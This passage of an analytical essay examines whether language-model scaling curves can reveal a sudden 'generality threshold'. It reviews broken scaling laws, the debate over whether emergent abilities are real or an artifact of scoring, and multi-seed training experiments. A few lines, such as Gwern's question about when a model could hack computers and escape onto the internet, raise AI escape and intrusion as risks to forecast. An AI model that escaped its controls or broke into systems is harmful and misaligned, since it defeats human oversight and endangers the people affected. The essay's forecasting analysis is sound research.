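Other curves bend gently. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) fits loss against compute with two power-law terms instead of one, so the slope changes as the faster-decaying term shrinks.

Whether the straight stretches should continue depends on why they are straight. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) predicts the data exponent from two measurements of the text: how quickly the next token becomes more predictable as the context gets longer (γ), and how quickly correlations between tokens fade with distance (β). The predicted exponent, γ/(2β), has no free parameters and matched the trained models. If the text determines the slope, there is little reason for the slope to change suddenly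 at some model size. But in the theory of *From Spectra to Joint Schedules in LLM Pre-training* (2026), power-law data are neither necessary nor sufficient for a power-law curve, and training can spend a long time in an intermediate regime before reaching the final one. A curve that is straight over eight orders of magnitude may therefore not stay straight over the next. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) sensibly treats a scaling law as a local empirical model, which can have different slopes in different regimes.

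None of these departures is a sudden drop in loss. A slower decline in loss at the largest model sizes is, if anything, the opposite of what would suggest a threshold.

### Broken scaling laws

Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, propose a formula that allows the slope to change. With one break, it is

y = a + b x^(−c₀) × (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁ f)

Here x is the scale and y is a loss, an error rate or some other score. The constant a is the limit that y approaches, and b sets the height of the curve. On logarithmic axes, y − a has a downward slope of c₀ when x is well below d and c₀ + c₁ when x is well above it. The constant f sets the width of the transition, and a small f gives a sharp corner. Each further break adds another factor in brackets.

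With enough breaks, this formula can fit almost any smooth curve, so it should be judged by how well it predicts results at larger scales. On a benchmark of 20 language tasks, its predictions were the most accurate on 75 percent of the tasks, compared with 10 percent for the best of four older formulas.

In the interview *Ethan Caballero on Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, Caballero applies the formula to the sharp left turn, which he proposes to define as a break from a slower trend to a faster one. This supplies much of what Soares left out, since people can measure a break's location, size and sharpness. But the definition is too broad, because four-digit addition has a sharp break of this kind, and a model that learns to add has not become generally competent. To identify a generality threshold, the definition would also have to require that the curves for many unrelated tasks break at about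 the same scale.

Caballero hoped that the formula could predict such turns, but his team's own addition experiment shows how hard that is. They trained small transformers on between 144 and 1,008 examples. The curve steepened at around 415 examples, but they could predict the rest of it only by including runs with at least 720. Even in a noiseless simulation, they needed data up to 415, almost at the break. A commenter on *Ethan Caballero on Broken Neural Scaling Laws* objected that the formula cannot predict when the next break will come. Caballero conceded this for sharp breaks but thought smooth ones could be predicted, though only with a very large number of repeated runs. Each point in the addition experiment was the average of more than a thousand runs, and no laboratory will train its largest model that many times.

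Recognizing a large break soon after it happens is much easier. Suppose the compute exponent for the overall loss doubled from 0.05 to 0.10 when the loss was 2. After one doubling of compute, the loss would be 1.87 instead of 1.93, and after a tenfold increase it would be 1.59 instead of 1.78.

### Changes too small to see in the average

Most abilities would move the overall loss far less than that. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) compares the loss to a seasonal average and a specific ability to the weather on one day. Any single task involves only a tiny fraction of what a model can output, so performance on it can change quickly while the overall loss barely moves.

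If a share s of tokens improves by g nats each, the average loss falls by s × g. Suppose an ability improves the prediction of 0.5 percent of tokens by 0.4 nats, which is equivalent to raising the probability of the correct token from 50 to 75 percent, for example. The average loss then falls by only 0.002 nats. Under Kaplan's compute law, doubling compute when the loss is 2 nats lowers it by 0.07 nats, about 35 times as much. The table gives the results for larger shares under the same law.

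| Share of tokens that improve by 0.4 nats | Fall in average loss (nats) | Extra compute with the same effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.002 | 2% |
| 2% | 0.008 | 8% |
| 5% | 0.02 | 22% |
| 10% | 0.04 | 50% |
| 25% | 0.10 | 180% |

Kaplan and colleagues estimated that runs differing only in their random seed vary by roughly 0.02 nats. The changes in the first two rows are too small to detect against that variation, and the third is doubtful. A fall of 0.04 nats would be noticeable if several models past the threshold all landed below the line, and a fall of 0.10 would probably be clear from a single run. To be detectable, a sudden cross-domain change would therefore have to improve about a tenth of all tokens by 0.4 nats, or a smaller share by more. The seed estimate is rough and dates from 2020, and if newer runs vary less, smaller changes would be detectable.

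A generality threshold might not affect as many as a tenth of tokens. Many tokens are already easy to predict, such as the second half of a long word or the rest of a stock phrase, and reasoning cannot predict others, such as a stranger's name. If better reasoning helped with only 2 percent of tokens, the average loss would fall by 0.008 nats, too little to notice. Measuring the loss separately for each subject would help. If the tokens that benefit made up a tenth of the text in mathematics papers, the loss on those papers would fall by 0.04 nats. Similar drops in law, biology and history at the same model size would be much better evidence of a threshold than anything in the overall curve.

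*Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines the loss on single tokens rather than the average. It draws on more than 110 training runs, with models of 290 million to 6 billion parameters trained on a mixture of Chinese and English text, mathematics, papers and code. The loss on a given token in its context typically stayed flat, fell over a short stretch of training, and then flattened again. The same token fell at about the same time in runs with different seeds. The number of tokens learned at each stage declined roughly as a power law. Wang and colleagues could reconstruct the slope of the overall loss curve from that distribution and a single typical shape for the drops, whether they plotted the curve against training steps, data or model size.

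This is good evidence for the picture behind the quantization model, in which many small steps add up to a smooth curve. It also bears on the threshold question, because if a large group of abilities had arrived together, the loss on many tokens would have dropped at once, producing a bulge in the distribution of learning times. A distribution close to a power law rules out a large bulge, but one containing half a percent of the tokens could still go unnoticed. Also, 6 billion parameters is small by current standards.

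### Gwern's objection

In 2021, during the debate between Christiano and Yudkowsky, one participant plotted GPT-3's score on Penn Treebank, an old test of text prediction, and concluded that the model was only a year or two ahead of the trend. Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer known for essays on scaling, replied that GPT-3's impact had nothing to do with that score. Loss alone does not explain why one model is useful while another with slightly higher loss is a toy. Gwern asked at what loss a model could hack computers and escape onto the internet, at what size a model would begin learning from examples in a prompt, and which ability would come next. These questions can't be answered from the trend line. In *Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern describes GPT-3 doing arithmetic, translating and unscrambling anagrams from prompts alone, after training only to predict the next word.

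Yudkowsky agreed and compared the gradualist argument to a shell game. He said the abilities people care about jump around, but gradualists point to a smooth line underneath and expect everyone to conclude that abilities will be smooth too. He allowed that someone who had watched AI develop on several other planets might know where on the line the jumps fall, but nobody has done that, so he can learn little of what he wants to know from the line.

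Christiano answered that people usually extrapolate performance on the tasks they care about, not loss. Another commenter challenged Yudkowsky to name a jump that Christiano would not expect and propose a bet on it. That is a fair demand, but it doesn't explain how loss relates to ability. Later work partly does. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) finds that, on most tasks, the best scores developers can reach with a given amount of pretraining compute follow a smooth S-shaped curve that stays stable over time. Mathematical reasoning is an exception, because better methods keep moving the curve. Fitting such a curve requires an existing test and existing models, so it would not have answered Gwern's question about escaping onto the internet.

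Gwern is right that the loss curve does not show which abilities appear at which model size, but it does limit how much can change from one model to the next. If the average loss falls by Δ between two models and no token gets worse, then at most a share Δ/g of tokens can have improved by g nats or more. With a fall of 0.07, at most 17.5 percent of tokens can have improved by 0.4 nats, and at most 7 percent by a full nat. A model therefore cannot become much better at predicting text on every subject without a visible drop in the curve. Anyone who agrees with Pachocki that a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict text should give smooth curves real weight.

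This limit is tighter when the models are closer in size. Under Kaplan's law for model size, the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 lowers the loss by about 30 percent, which leaves room for almost any change. The limit also applies only to how well a model predicts, not to how useful its predictions are. In the earlier example of coding agents, a modest gain in reliability made the agents much more useful.

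### Unfamiliar text and untrained domains

Kaplan and colleagues also measured loss on text from sources that their models had not trained on, including books and Wikipedia. It fell in parallel with the loss on the training source, and the gap between the two was small and grew very slowly. A model's loss on the other sources depended almost entirely on its loss on the training source, not on its depth or how long it had trained. The gap did not narrow at any size up to 1.5 billion parameters, as it should have if the models had suddenly begun to generalize much better outside their training data.

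This result comes closer than any other loss measurement to testing the claim about new domains, but the domains were not very new. A model trained on millions of web pages has already been exposed to most of the subjects that appear in books and encyclopedias. Loss can also only be measured on text that someone has written, and most of what people have written about is already in the pretraining data. A model's loss on biology papers measures how well it predicts what biologists write, not whether it could plan an experiment whose outcome nobody knows, notice that it was going wrong, and fix it.

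The formula from the previous section gives a rough estimate of the difference. Suppose someone starts with even odds that a threshold exists. If they mean a threshold in how well models predict human writing on all subjects, they might think the existing curves had an 80 percent chance of revealing it. Smooth curves should then lower their probability to 17 percent. If they mean a threshold in acting competently where there is no text to learn from, they might put that chance at 20 percent, and the same curves should lower their probability only to 44 percent. Soares's claim is about this second kind of threshold. The 80 and 20 percent figures are guesses.

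## Sudden jumps on single tasks and the effect of the metric

A loss curve averages over everything a model predicts, so finding out whether a model can add requires testing it on addition. When researchers plotted scores on single tasks against model size, some scores stayed near zero as size grew by several orders of magnitude, then rose steeply. The best-known reports of these jumps date from 2022, and current models are far more capable than the ones studied then. But the reports started a dispute over whether the models had changed suddenly or only appeared to, and that dispute helps in deciding what a jump in a score is evidence of.

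### The reports of 2022

Ganguli and colleagues gave three examples of sudden jumps. GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1 percent of three-digit additions right, the 13-billion-parameter model got 8 percent, and the 175-billion-parameter model got 80 percent. The second example is MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, including law, history and mathematics, on which guessing scores 25 percent. Versions of DeepMind's Gopher with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30 percent, and the 280-billion-parameter version scored 60 percent. The jump was smaller in the third example, writing short programs. The share of programs that worked rose from 6 to 13 percent when Google increased its model from 68 to 138 billion parameters, after very small gains over the previous hundredfold increase in size.

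*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an emergent ability as one that larger models have and smaller models lack, and later work uses this definition. Performance stays near random up to some scale and then rises well above random, so nobody could have predicted the rise by extending the curve from the smaller models. Many of the paper's examples use few-shot prompting, in which the prompt contains a few solved examples and the model has to solve a new problem without further training.

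They also sorted the 210 tasks in BIG-Bench by hand. They classed 67 as emergent, 58 as improving smoothly, and 45 as tasks on which every model stayed at chance. The other 40 fit none of these groups, often because the results were too noisy. They concede that the sorting is partly subjective, since it depends on what counts as near random. They found no clear pattern across types of task. Arithmetic and mathematics had a fairly low share of emergent tasks, while analogical reasoning, truthfulness and emotional understanding had some of the highest. Jason Wei, the first author, later collected more cases in a blog post, *137 emergent abilities of large language models*.

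If many different abilities appeared at about the same training compute, that would be good evidence of a generality threshold. Wei and colleagues list the training compute at which 22 abilities appeared, and 15 of them appeared between 10^23 and 5 × 10^23 operations. But most developers' largest models at the time were also in this range, and few models used slightly less compute, so the abilities may only seem to have appeared together.

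| Model family | Neighboring sizes (parameters) | Increase in parameters | Increase in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 13 billion and 175 billion | 13-fold | 14-fold |
| Gopher | 7.1 billion and 280 billion | 39-fold | 43-fold |
| Chinchilla | 7.1 billion and 70 billion | 10-fold | 66-fold |
| PaLM | 62 billion and 540 billion | 9-fold | 9-fold |
| LaMDA | 69 billion and 137 billion | 2-fold | 5-fold |

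Nobody tested a model between the two sizes in any of these rows. If GPT-3 models gained one ability at 20 billion parameters and another at 150 billion, both would first show up in the results at 175 billion. In the earlier example of a hundred tasks with evenly spread thresholds, a step as wide as Gopher's would add 33 unrelated tasks at once.

Other abilities appeared far from this cluster. Writing out intermediate steps began to help with eight-digit addition in a model with only 40 million parameters, trained with about 9 × 10^19 operations. At the other extreme, no model did better than chance on Word in Context, a test of word meaning, until PaLM was trained with 2.5 × 10^24 operations. GPT-3's developers had attributed its failure on that test to its design or training objective and suggested a different architecture, but more scale turned out to be enough.

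The scale at which an ability appears also varies between models. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, the 62-billion-parameter PaLM beat chance while the largest GPT-3 and LaMDA models did not, even though this PaLM model was smaller and was trained with less compute. Wei and colleagues suggest that better training data and differences in architecture may explain this.

MMLU looks most like a jump across domains. The 7-billion-parameter versions of Gopher and Chinchilla scored about 25 percent in all four of its subject groups. The largest versions did much better in all four, with the biggest gains in the humanities and social sciences and the smallest in science and mathematics. Wei and colleagues found this striking because it could mean that answering questions on a wide range of topics requires a certain scale. However, all 57 subjects share one answer format. The compute gaps between the 7-billion-parameter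 and largest versions were also 43-fold and 66-fold, so the data can't show whether the subjects improved together or one after another.

### How strict scoring produces a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, offered a different explanation. They argued that the models improve smoothly and that the scoring makes the improvement look sudden. This is the metric explanation. It starts from a scaling law in which the loss ℓ on each token falls as the number of parameters N grows:

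ℓ(N) = (N/c)^α, with α below zero

By the definition of loss, the model then gives the correct token a probability of

p(N) = exp(−ℓ(N))

Suppose that an answer is K tokens long and that a model gets credit only if every token is right. If errors are independent, then

accuracy ≈ p^K

A score can instead give partial credit. Token edit distance counts how many tokens someone would have to add, delete or change to correct the answer:

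edit distance ≈ K × (1 − p)

Under this metric, the score falls in proportion to the improvement in p. Under the strict score, a small percentage improvement in p raises the score by about K times that percentage, because the probabilities multiply.

Suppose an answer is 50 tokens long and per-token accuracy rises from 0.90 to 0.99. The expected number of wrong tokens falls from 5 to 0.5, while the chance of getting all 50 right rises from 0.5 percent to 60.5 percent. The table shows the chance of getting every token right for other lengths.

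| Tokens or steps in a row | 0.90 each | 0.95 each | 0.99 each | 0.999 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 95% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 5 | 59% | 77% | 95% | 99.5% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 8% | 60.5% | 95% |
| 500 | about 0 | about 0 | 0.7% | 61% |

Multiple-choice tests distort measurements of progress in another way. A model gets full credit for a question if it assigns the right option the highest probability and no credit otherwise, so the right option's probability can rise for a long time without changing the score.

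Schaeffer and colleagues add two further causes: too few large models and too few test questions. A model with a true accuracy of 0.5 percent will fail every question on a 100-question test 61 percent of the time, and a researcher may then conclude that it lacks the ability altogether. On a 10,000-question test, it would get about 50 right.

GPT-3's addition scores are consistent with a smooth fall in per-token loss as model size increases. Under the formula, the ratio of two models' per-token losses equals the ratio of the logarithms of their accuracies, whatever the length of the answer. If accuracy rose from 8 percent at 13 billion parameters to 80 percent at 175 billion, the loss on the answer tokens must have fallen by a factor of 11. A power law through those two points has an exponent of 0.93. At 6 billion parameters it gives an accuracy of about 0.6 percent, which fits the reported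 scores of under 1 percent for smaller models. However, two points and an upper limit are too little data to test the curve properly.

But that curve is very steep. With Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of 0.076 for overall loss, the same increase in size would have lowered the loss by only 18 percent. Strict scoring can explain why GPT-3's addition curve stays nearly flat and then rises sharply, but not why the models improved so much faster at addition than at predicting text in general.

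### Tests of the metric explanation

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested the idea on GPT-3 and its instruction-trained versions. They asked models of four sizes to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers, with two solved examples in each prompt. As model size increased, accuracy on four- and five-digit answers jumped when they scored each answer as right or wrong, but performance improved steadily when they scored the same answers by edit distance. With more test questions, they found that even the smallest model beat chance. As the formula predicts, accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, while the edit distance grew roughly in proportion to length.

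This is a good experiment because the answers stay the same and only the scoring changes. It shows that strict scoring made the arithmetic curves look more abrupt than they were. It is weaker evidence that the underlying curve has no bend. Four points can't rule out a bend between the two largest models, which had 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, a 26-fold difference.

The second test used published BIG-Bench results, since most of the other model families were not open to outside researchers. To look for jumps, Schaeffer and colleagues took a formula from the BIG-Bench project:

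emergence score = ± (highest result − lowest result) / √(median squared step between neighboring sizes)

The emergence score is positive if the highest result comes from a larger model than the lowest. If five models of increasing size score 1, 2, 2, 3 and 60, the emergence score is 59. If they score 0, 15, 30, 45 and 60, it is 4. Of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics, at most five produced a high emergence score. In Wei's hand-made list of emergent abilities, over 92 percent of the BIG-Bench cases came from two metrics, multiple-choice grade and exact match.

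That figure doesn't show on its own that the metrics cause the jumps. If most BIG-Bench tasks use those two metrics, most emergent tasks will too, whatever the cause. It would be better to compare how often tasks scored with each metric are emergent. Schaeffer and colleagues also point out that BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics per task and about 10 model families. There are therefore almost 90,000 combinations, and some will show a jump by chance.

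LaMDA showed sudden jumps on some tasks under multiple-choice grading. The jumps disappeared when "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" rescored LaMDA's answers on those tasks with the Brier score, which measures the squared difference between the probabilities a model gives to the options and the correct answer.

In the third test, Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately produced jumps in image-processing networks that nobody had described as emergent. One group of networks learned to compress and reconstruct small photographs, and their average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When the researchers instead counted only the images whose error was below a chosen cutoff, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear suddenly. With handwritten digits, they gave credit only when a network classified a whole set correctly. A network that classifies about 90 percent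 of single digits correctly gets a set of ten right only 35 percent of the time. They got the same effect with transformers that had to classify every character in a handwritten sequence.

The image experiments prove that the choice of metric alone can create an apparent jump, but they can't show that this happened in any particular language model. One of the published curves that Schaeffer and colleagues imitated, for a task about the periodic table, is not a clear case of emergence, because Wei and colleagues had listed that task as improving smoothly.

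Schaeffer and colleagues narrowed their claim between versions. Their preprint of May 2023 called the choice of metric "likely wholly responsible for emergent abilities". The published version calls it possibly responsible for some claimed emergent abilities, and allows that others might be genuinely abrupt. Neither version claims that language models cannot have emergent abilities, so people who cite the paper as proof that emergence is an illusion overstate its claim.

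### Exact success and partial credit

Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* illustrates the case for partial credit with the sum 100 + 278. An answer of 376 is wrong but much closer than −9.34, and a strict score treats them alike. In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei uses a similar example to argue against partial credit. Someone who asks ChatGPT for 15 + 23 wants 38, and in Wei's view any credit for 37 would be arbitrary and unhelpful for testing whether the model can do the task.

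Metrics that give partial credit are better for showing whether a model's behavior changed abruptly, while metrics that require exact success are often better for showing when the model became useful. Someone worried about AI systems breaking into computers has reason to care about exact success, because an attack that almost works may accomplish nothing. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best metric depends on what people want, and they knew of no research on whether human judgments of quality also have thresholds.

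A more direct reply is that some jumps remain under softer metrics. In 2022, before the mirage paper, Wei and colleagues measured the loss on the correct answer for six emergent BIG-Bench tasks. The loss improved with size even among small LaMDA models that scored near chance, which supports the metric explanation. But on the three tasks that required a written answer, the loss curve also bent at the model size where scores began to rise sharply. Wei emphasizes one of these tasks, transliteration from the International Phonetic Alphabet, where the bend is large and hard to predict.

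Wei and colleagues also rescored three tasks with metrics that give partial credit, and the jumps stayed in the same places. This part of the reply is weaker, because some of those metrics can themselves change sharply. BLEU, for instance, compares sequences of up to four consecutive words or tokens, and it can give a score of zero when no sequence of four matches, even if every shorter one does. In Schaeffer and colleagues' simulations, both BLEU and a version of ROUGE, another measure of overlap, fell sharply when the error rate per token rose slightly. The bends in the loss are stronger evidence against the metric explanation, which assumes that loss changes smoothly. However, each point usually comes from only one training run, and runs that differ only in their random seed can end with different abilities.

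Wei also answers two complaints about the graphs. The first is that the logarithmic size axis creates the jump. He replotted the arithmetic results on a linear axis and found the same spike between 7 and 13 billion parameters. The second is that the curve would look smooth if developers trained enough models of intermediate size. He grants that this may be true, but argues that performance would still be flat up to some size and then start to rise, and that one could not predict the rise by extrapolating from the flat part. He is right that such a curve is still surprising. But anyone looking for a threshold needs to know whether the rise takes a doubling of model size or a hundredfold increase, and the 2022 data often don't show which.

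### Whether the jumps are predictable

The mirage paper describes progress under softer metrics as both smooth and predictable. Predictability matters more for safety, because developers can prepare for a sudden ability if they know when it will appear. Wei agrees that a smooth substitute metric would be very valuable if it could predict exact success, but when he wrote, he had seen no substantial evidence that any did. He contrasts GPT-4's loss on some evaluations, which OpenAI could predict from models with a thousandth of the compute, with behaviors that researchers couldn't predict even from models with half the compute. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, similarly told Quanta Magazine that the mirage paper doesn't explain how to tell in advance which metrics will jump or when, so she considers the abilities still unpredictable. Researchers have since proposed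 forecasting methods to address this problem.

Boaz Barak, in *Emergent abilities and grokking*, gives a reason why prediction might stay difficult even if the metric explanation is correct. He compares a model to an athlete learning to jump over a one-meter hurdle. The athlete's jump height increases gradually with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply around one meter. Someone who measured jump height would be able to predict that sharp rise.

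But Barak does not conclude that emergence is an illusion. Many real tasks, especially those that involve reasoning, require a long series of steps, and one mistake can send the rest off course, so success depends on every step, as in the repeated-success formula. A researcher must know the steps to forecast success from them, and Barak points out that people often do not know how to break a task down until they have solved it. Addition is unusually easy to break down because its steps are digits, but there is no agreed list of steps for finding a new drug or running a company. Even with an exact forecast of the next model's loss, people might still not be able to predict which new tasks the model will manage.

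The metric explanation doesn't cover one case from his own work with colleagues well. They trained networks to determine whether certain bits contained an odd or even number of ones. The error rate dropped abruptly, and so did the loss, even though loss is a continuous metric. Only the networks' internal weights on the relevant bits had been improving gradually, and nobody could have found that improvement by rescoring the networks' answers.

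### Thresholds that appear in loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) made the most detailed empirical reply in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, where they plotted task scores against pretraining loss instead of model size. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and tested them on 12 datasets. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whether they were small models trained on a lot of text or larger ones trained on less.

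On eight of the datasets, scores improved steadily from the start. The other four were MMLU, the Chinese exam C-Eval, the GSM8K math word problems, and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. On these, every model scored no better than guessing until its loss fell to about 2.2, and then scores began to climb. Du and colleagues tested copies of their three main models saved about every 43 billion tokens of training, so the objection about wide gaps between models is much weaker here.

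Du and colleagues then checked the two exams with continuous metrics. The probability that the models gave to the correct option stayed flat until the loss fell to the threshold, and then rose. The Brier score started improving earlier, but they explain that this need not support Schaeffer and colleagues, because a model can improve its Brier score a great deal just by becoming less overconfident. For example, a model that knows nothing about a four-option exam will average 1.5 if it always gives option A a probability of 100 percent, and 0.75 if it always gives each option 25 percent, where lower is better. On such an exam, only a score below 0.75 shows that a model knows something.

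They apply the same argument to the four BIG-Bench tasks on which LaMDA's jumps had disappeared. They calculate that only the largest LaMDA model did better than guessing. If so, the smaller models' smooth improvement was not progress at the tasks. This calculation relies on their guess that Schaeffer and colleagues had divided each Brier score by the number of options. The general point about Brier scores is sound even if that guess is wrong, and it makes the LaMDA rescoring the weakest of the mirage paper's tests. The arithmetic tests are unaffected because they do not use Brier scores.

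The reply is also incomplete, because Du and colleagues used continuous metrics only for the exams. For the math problems, they counted exactly correct final answers, each reached after several written steps. Strict scoring can make gradual progress look like a threshold on this kind of task.

All four datasets began to improve at about the same loss, which is the most interesting result for the question of a generality threshold. A shared answer format is not enough to explain this, because the math problems require a written answer, and RACE, a reading test with a format similar to MMLU's, improved from the beginning. Du and colleagues suggest that the four datasets are simply harder than the others. It is also possible that exams and math problems depend on a common ability that the models gained at around that point.

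These results fall well short of showing a generality threshold. Two of the four datasets are exams and a third is a translation of the fourth, so they cover only two kinds of task, each in two languages. The other eight datasets showed no change at the same point. Scores on the four rose gradually once the loss fell below 2.2, so the curves have a bend instead of a step. Du and colleagues' definition of an emergent ability includes such bends, because it requires only that the ability be absent at higher losses and present at lower ones. They do not claim that larger models will show more of them. Other developers cannot look for the same number in their own records, because the value of the loss depends on the tokenizer and the training text.

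### From one task to many domains

The two sides now agree that a sudden rise in accuracy is weak evidence that a model changed suddenly, because strict scoring, small tests and widely spaced models can all produce one. That doesn't make every rise an artifact. The loss bends on some tasks, and the probability of correct answers bends on two exams, so continuous metrics do not always remove the suddenness.

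Either way, the dispute is about performance on one task at a time. The post *emergent abilities of large language models linkpost*, whose author had argued against a sudden threshold of general intelligence, calls Wei and colleagues' paper strong evidence of surprising jumps, though not enough to resolve that debate entirely. The claim about jumps is fair, but surprising jumps on single tasks are expected if skills have separate thresholds, as in the quantization model, and separate thresholds do not amount to a jump in general ability. If Schaeffer and colleagues were right about every published case, that would remove some evidence for sudden learning but would not rule out a generality threshold at a larger scale. Evidence for such a threshold would have to show unrelated tasks jumping together, even if Schaeffer and colleagues were wrong about every case.

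In-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, may be a common cause of many of these jumps, and it deserves more attention than the 2022 papers gave it. Few-shot tests depend on it, so a model that suddenly became better at it could improve on many of them at once, even if it had learned nothing new about their subjects. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) cites work on whether emergent abilities are just in-context learning. If they are, the 67 BIG-Bench tasks are less varied than they appear, because one skill would be behind many of the jumps. This would also be a small example of the overhang that Krakovna and colleagues described.

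The metric explanation suggests another way a broad and sudden change could happen. Suppose that AI agents make mistakes at about the same rate per step in programming, legal work and planning experiments, and that this rate falls smoothly from 10 percent to 1 percent. On 50-step tasks, they would go from almost always failing to succeeding more than half the time, in all three fields at about the same time. An employer who needed such tasks done would see agents go from useless to useful across the whole business, even though a plot of mistakes per step would show only a smooth decline.

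The same formula limits how broad the change can be. An agent has an even chance of finishing a task when the number of steps is about 0.69 divided by its error rate per step. That is about 7 steps at an error rate of 10 percent, 69 at 1 percent, and 690 at 0.1 percent. When 50-step tasks first become practical, 500-step tasks still fail more than 99 percent of the time. Each tenfold cut in the error rate makes it practical to do tasks ten times as long, so if error rates fall steadily, the range of practical work also grows steadily. For a sudden change across most of the economy, either much of the valuable work would have to need about the same number of steps, or the error rate would have to fall very quickly.

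The error rate could fall quickly if models learn to correct their mistakes. The formula assumes that one error ruins the task, but a good programmer finds and fixes most of their own errors. By the same arithmetic, an agent that repairs 90 percent of its errors can handle tasks ten times as long as one that repairs none, and an agent that repairs 99 percent can handle tasks a hundred times as long. Error correction is also useful in nearly every field, so it is a more plausible cause of a jump across many fields at once than addition or transliteration. Models have little chance to correct errors on short exam questions. To test whether error correction improves suddenly, researchers would have to give agents long tasks in several unrelated fields and record how many mistakes they make, how many they repair, and whether they finish.

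## Experiments that repeat training or follow it step by step

Most of the curves in the dispute over emergent abilities come from one training run per model size, so they mix the effect of size with the effect of the random seed, which sets a network's starting parameters and the order of its training text. Researchers can separate the two by training the same small model hundreds of times with different seeds. They can also save copies of a model during training, called checkpoints, and test each one to see whether an ability arrives suddenly within a single run.

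### Hundreds of runs at each size

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on two tasks that test whether a model has learned a general rule. For addition, the models trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and were tested on 40 digits. For counting from one number to another, they trained on sequences of up to 30 and were tested on sequences of 60. The team trained 200 models of each size on addition and 250 of each size on counting, varying only the seed.

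At many model sizes, the scores fell into a low group and a high group, with few runs in between. A curve drawn through one run from each size jumps wherever it passes from the low group to the high one. On the counting task, the runs with seed 93 produced a sharp jump and those with seed 205 produced nearly a straight line, although both series used the same data and settings.

The most common score on the addition task jumped at a particular size, much like the published curves for emergent abilities. But the average score and the share of runs that scored above 20 percent rose more gradually. This suggests that the probability of success usually changed smoothly, even when the scores of single runs jumped.

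The one real break came at the smallest sizes, where no addition model generalized to longer numbers. Very successful runs appeared suddenly when the models reached three layers, or two attention heads per layer. Attention heads control how much a transformer draws on each earlier token. Zhao and colleagues call this threshold the minimum capacity for the task. On counting, one-layer models were nearly perfect at the lengths they were trained on but failed at longer ones, however wide they were. So some thresholds in model size are real, but they can lie well below the size at which a typical run succeeds, and a researcher who does only one run per size will probably overestimate them.

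The metric explanation does not account for the two groups. Zhao and colleagues rescored the addition models by averaging the highest token loss in each answer over all the answers. This measure has no cutoff that could turn a small change into a large one, and the runs still formed two groups.

On the counting task, making four-layer models wider lowered their average score over part of the range of widths before raising it again. Successful runs kept improving with width, but the average fell because fewer runs succeeded. Someone who trained only one model of each size could have concluded that larger models were losing the ability.

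### How single runs turn a slope into a step

Suppose a successful run scores 90 percent on some task and a failed run scores zero. At five model sizes, the chance of success is 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 percent. The table shows the average score over many runs and three curves that a researcher might get from one run per size.

| | Size 1 | Size 2 | Size 3 | Size 4 | Size 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
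| Chance of success | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| Average score over many runs | 9 | 27 | 45 | 63 | 81 |
| Single runs, first example | 0 | 0 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Single runs, second example | 0 | 0 | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| Single runs, third example | 0 | 90 | 0 | 90 | 90 |

The average success rate rises in a straight line, but an experiment with one run at each size shows a single clean step 57 percent of the time. The results go up and down 41 percent of the time, and in the remaining 2 percent every run fails or every run succeeds. Two teams that did the same experiment and both found a clean step would place it between the same two sizes only 29 percent of the time.

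Scaling curves that go up and down should alert researchers to the effect of random seeds, but those who collect examples of emergence tend to set such curves aside. Wei and colleagues left many noisy BIG-Bench tasks unclassified. If some of that noise came from chance differences between seeds, those differences probably also produced some of the clean jumps on their list of emergent tasks.

Luck of this kind averages out over many unrelated tasks. If a hundred tasks had these same success rates, and luck on each was independent of luck on the others, a single run per size would pass about 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 of them. Each step would add 20, give or take about six, so a jump of 60 would need another explanation. But if all hundred tasks depended on one mechanism that each run either acquired or missed, a single run would pass either all of them or none. A smoothly rising probability of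 acquiring the mechanism could then produce a broad jump, which would still be real for the people who used the model.

When language models are trained repeatedly, their scores are consistent with averaging. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports that three runs with different seeds had average scores of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 on a set of standard tasks. But three runs are too few to rule out occasional failures. If one run in ten went badly wrong, all three would still look normal 73 percent of the time.

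### Two groups in language models

Pretraining a language model hundreds of times costs too much, so Zhao and colleagues started with two pretrained models from the open Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. They replaced the weights in the last attention layer and the output layer with random numbers, then trained the models further on news articles mixed with practice questions for MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects. They repeated this with up to 80 different sets of random numbers for each mixture.

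When practice questions made up 5 percent of the text, most of the smaller models scored near zero because they didn't give an answer in the required form. At 10 percent, some still scored near zero, while the rest scored at least 25 percent, the score expected from guessing. Above 20 percent, every run scored around 25 percent or better. The larger model already did so consistently at 10 percent, so increasing model size had a similar effect to adding practice questions.

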